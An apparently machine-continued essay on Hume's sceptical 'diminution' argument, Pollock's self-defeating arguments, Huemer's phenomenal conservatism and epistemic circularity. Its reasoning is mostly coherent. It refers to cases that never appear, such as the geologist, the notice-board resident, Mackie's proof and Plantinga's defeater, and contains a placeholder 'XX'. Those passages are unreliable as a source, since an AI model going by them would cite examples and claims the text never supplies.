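In the eighteenth century, David Hume's *Of scepticism with regard to reason* based a more radical doubt on the fact that people make mistakes. Hume observes that merchants don't fully trust their arithmetic, so they lay out long accounts in ways that help them catch errors. But a long addition consists of simple ones, and it would be certain if each of them were. He concludes that even the simplest sum is only probable.

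Suppose a bookkeeper adds up a column and gets £860. Hume's argument then runs as follows:

1. She has made mistakes before, so she should be less confident in the total.
2. Her estimate of how often she makes mistakes could also be wrong, so she should lower her confidence again.
3. She could be wrong about how good she is at making such estimates, which calls for another reduction, and so on without end.
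4. Nothing can survive endless reductions, so in the end she should have no confidence in the total at all.

If she starts out certain and each check multiplies her credence by 0.9, her credence first falls below one half at the seventh check and below 0.1 at the 22nd. Adding up the column again would be different, because it would give her new evidence. Hume himself says that mathematicians become more confident each time they go over a proof.

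Most critics have dismissed this argument. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments" ever to fool a genius, and notes that many important books on Hume ignore it.

The obvious weakness is step 2. The bookkeeper may have misjudged her reliability, but she could have underestimated it as easily as overestimated it. Suppose she thinks she is right 90% of the time, then decides the true figure is equally likely to be 80% or 100%. The average is still 90%, so her credence in the total should not change. She should lower it only if she has reason to think she overestimated her reliability.

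Repeated multiplication also treats an unreliable judgement as if it were a false one. If the bookkeeper applied it to the claims that the total is even and that it is odd, her credence in each would approach zero, although one of them must be true. If she completely distrusted her addition, she should give each claim a credence of about 0.5.

Even if every check did lower her confidence, it would not have to disappear. Hume says no finite quantity can survive a decrease repeated for ever, but one can if the decreases shrink quickly enough. If the first check removes a tenth of her confidence, the next a hundredth of what is left, the next a thousandth, and so on, her confidence never falls below 0.89.

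Hume used the argument to support a theory about belief, not to make anyone a sceptic. He says that nobody has ever sincerely held that everything is uncertain, because nature makes us form judgements just as it makes us breathe. If belief came from reasoning alone, he thought, the argument would destroy it. But people who find no fault in the argument go on believing things as before, so belief must be more a matter of feeling. The doubts have little effect because the mind cannot easily follow a long series of them. According to Millican (2025), in *Hume's Sceptical Crisis, and His Second Thoughts*, Hume concluded that our beliefs are rationally unsustainable but that we are humanly unable to give them up. If the multiplication is a mistake, however, this argument does not show that reason requires us to give them up, and Hume needs other evidence for his theory.

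### Reason and the doubt about reason

Hume also discusses a quick reply to sceptics. If their arguments are strong, reason must have some authority, and if they are weak, they cannot overturn conclusions reached by reasoning. Hume rejects this reply because it treats the strength of the sceptical arguments as fixed. He compares reason to a monarch and the sceptic to an enemy who has to act under a document with the monarch's seal. The document has only as much authority as the monarch, so as it weakens the monarch it also weakens itself, until neither has any authority left.

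This is a good answer to the quick reply, since an argument can give us grounds to distrust reason even if that distrust then weakens the argument. But it doesn't follow that we end up with neither the argument nor our trust in reason. When the geologist dropped the hypothesis of magnetic ore, she lost her reason to distrust the tape. Trust in reason might similarly recover as the argument against it weakens.

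If our trust in reason recovers as the sceptical argument loses force, it could settle at a level between full trust and none. Suppose that trusting the argument completely would remove all our trust in reason, and trusting it by half would remove half. We trust the argument only as much as we trust reason, so if *t* is our trust in reason, *t* = 1 − *t*, which gives *t* = 0.5. At that level the argument has just enough force to keep our trust where it is. Hume arrives at zero because he never restores the lost trust, even after the argument that removed it has lost its force, and he does not explain why.

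### Pollock on self-defeating arguments

Arguments that undercut their own steps, as the resident's reasoning about the notice board did, are also a problem for anyone who wants to state the rules of ordinary reasoning. Pollock calls these arguments self-defeating in *Self-Defeating Arguments*. He first thought they were a minor technical matter, but later decided that they could cripple defeasible reasoning in general.

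The danger arises because a contradiction implies everything in standard logic. Suppose Smith and Jones again disagree about the rain, and a reliable friend says that the library is open. Someone could deduce from Smith's and Jones's contradictory statements that the library is closed. If this argument were as strong as the friend's testimony, the two would defeat each other, and any disagreement about the weather could defeat every defeasible belief we have. Pollock therefore rules that a self-defeating argument is defeated outright and cannot defeat anything else.

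In one of Pollock's examples, a newspaper reports that a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. Any given ticket is almost certain to lose, so a reader concludes of each one that it will lose. Together, these conclusions imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the report they were based on. Pollock thinks the reader should go on believing the report. Given that some ticket will win, the million conclusions about individual tickets defeat one another, so the reader should believe only that each ticket is very unlikely to win.

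In another example, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. We know that people generally tell the truth, but that Robert becomes unreliable around pink elephants. We infer from his statement that the elephant looks pink, and therefore that it is pink. But then Robert is unreliable, so we lose our reason to think that the elephant looks pink. Rejecting only the conclusion that he is unreliable would not be enough, because it follows deductively from the elephant's being pink and what we know about Robert. *Justification and Defeat* concludes that we should not believe that the elephant looks pink, although we can still believe that Robert said so.

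In both examples we should reject the self-defeating argument's conclusion. We can still believe the newspaper report, because the mistake is in the inferences drawn from it, but we lose our belief about how the elephant looks, because no other step in that argument is weaker. So showing that a sceptical argument defeats itself does not show that we can keep all its premises. Defenders of reason also have to find a faulty step, as Hume's critics did with the multiplication.

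### Huemer on appearances

Michael Huemer uses a charge of self-defeat to support a theory of justification. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), he defends the principle that if something seems to you to be so, and you have no defeater, you have at least some justification for believing it. "Seems" covers perception, memory, introspection and intellectual intuition. Something can seem true to you even if you don't believe it. For example, it seems obvious to many people that there is a set for every condition one can state, even after they learn that this leads to contradictions.

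Huemer argues that people who reject this principle defeat themselves:

1. Leaving aside faith, self-deception and the like, people base their beliefs on how things seem to them.
2. What a belief is based on must be able to justify it, or the belief is unjustified.
3. So if appearances cannot justify beliefs, none of these beliefs is justified, and that includes the belief that appearances cannot justify beliefs.

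This is a charge of self-undermining, since Huemer says only that his opponents' view cannot be both true and justified.

One rival theory is reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it. Reliabilists can reject step 2, because on their theory a belief does not have to be based on whatever makes it justified. Beillard (2016), in *Phenomenal Conservatism, Reflection and Self-Defeat*, adds that if Huemer's own principle is correct, a person to whom reliabilism seems true, and who is aware of no reason to doubt it, may well be justified in believing it. In that case, the belief does not defeat itself. Huemer could reply that a perfectly rational reliabilist would notice a problem on reflection. Beillard thinks this version of the argument may work, but only if the same kind of reflection also makes belief in Huemer's principle self-defeating.

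Michael DePaul points out that Huemer's principle requires the absence of defeaters, and people don't base their beliefs on that absence. Huemer answers that it is only a requirement for justification, while reliabilists treat reliability as a source of justification. But Beillard observes that reliabilists could call reliability a mere requirement too.

Mizrahi (2014), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments*, argues that supporters of other theories can construct arguments like Huemer's for their own views. Huemer replies that these arguments have false premises. He thinks the belief that 2 + 1 = 3, for example, is plausibly based on the fact that it seems true. This may be right, but it means his argument depends on a claim about how people form beliefs, which his opponents do not have to accept.

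The argument also seems too weak to refute a theory that trusts only some appearances. Laurence BonJour accepts introspection and careful intuition as sources of justification, but not sensory experience on its own. Someone who rejected Huemer's principle because of a careful intuition could therefore be justified by BonJour's standard. Huemer argues separately that BonJour's distinctions are not basic. We value care because it usually prevents mistakes, but if we discovered that thinking for too long made our intuitions worse, we would prefer quick ones. This is a reasonable objection to BonJour, but it does not show that he defeats himself.

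### Premises borrowed from an opponent

Someone who holds that no belief is justified has to admit that this applies to scepticism too. The sceptic's best defence is to present the argument as a reductio ad absurdum, which supposes something to show that it leads to a contradiction. The sceptic can then use premises without believing them, reasoning from claims accepted by an opponent who trusts reason to the conclusion that reason is untrustworthy. If that conclusion undermines the premises, only the opponent loses beliefs.

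This defence is legitimate but limited. On Pollock's theory, merely supposing a defeater for a belief does not defeat it, so supposing that the lights are red gives nobody a reason to doubt the colour of a tomato. But the theory does allow proofs like Mackie's, whose conclusion no longer depends on the supposition. A sceptic could in this way suppose that reason is trustworthy and conclude that it isn't. But the sceptic reaches this conclusion by reasoning, so cannot consistently rely on it. It is safer for the sceptic to claim only that the opponent's beliefs conflict.

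Opponents can then choose which belief to give up. Hume's argument depends on three claims that cannot all be true:

- Reasoning justifies some of our beliefs.
- A rational person has to make every further check.
- Every check removes a tenth of the remaining justification.

If three claims cannot all be true, a person's credences in them cannot add up to more than 2. Someone who gives the first 0.95 and the second 0.9 can give the third at most 0.15. She can reject the third claim and keep trusting reason. Sextus's opponents could likewise look for a better definition of proof. So a reductio spares sceptics from defending their own premises, but it threatens reason only if opponents are at least as sure of the other premises as they are that reason can be trusted.

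### Defending reason by reasoning

A sceptic might complain that these opponents have used reason to decide in favour of reason. Plantinga's claim that nothing can defeat his defeater relies on the same complaint. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston argued that this kind of circularity is unavoidable if we want to show that perception, memory and reasoning are reliable. Bondy tentatively concludes in *Against epistemic circularity* that epistemically circular arguments are never legitimate. If both are right, we cannot give a legitimate argument that our basic sources of belief are reliable. Those sources may still be reliable, and we may be entitled to trust them without an argument.

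Talbott denies that epistemic circularity is a fallacy, and discusses how people reason about their own memory. Suppose a woman remembers hanging up her keys but finds them in her coat, and remembers posting a letter that is still on her desk. After several such incidents, she concludes that her memory is getting worse. Her conclusion is sensible, even though she has to rely on her memory of the incidents to reach it and it gives her some reason to doubt that memory.

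Her reasoning looks hopeless if every premise has to be secure before she can draw a conclusion from it. Talbott thinks that in defeasible reasoning, people instead adjust their beliefs together until they reach an equilibrium. Someone solving a crossword may likewise change an answer that seemed right if it does not fit the crossing words. The woman might end up doubting her memory for small recent events while still trusting her recollection that her memory has often let her down.

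Talbott accepts that some circular reasoning is irrational, but thinks its circularity does not explain why. Likelihoods can often explain the irrationality instead. Suppose a man with only one thermometer sees that it reads 30 degrees, concludes that it is 30 degrees, and notes that the thermometer was right. After he does this a hundred times, the thermometer has a perfect record, but a broken one would have the same record, so the record is no evidence of accuracy.

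*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a better way of using a source to test itself, which is to check whether the many details of a witness's testimony fit together. Suppose they would all fit nine times in ten if the witness were accurate, but only once in a hundred if the witness were making things up. Finding that they fit then favours accuracy over fabrication by 90 to 1. This evidence is much weaker if the witness could have rehearsed a consistent story.

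The coherence of our reasoning could support its reliability, much as Talbott thinks coherent experience can reassure someone who has taken XX. This won't convince anyone who refuses to trust reasoning at all, but it can help someone with only partial doubts, just as the woman with the failing memory can learn which of her memories to trust.
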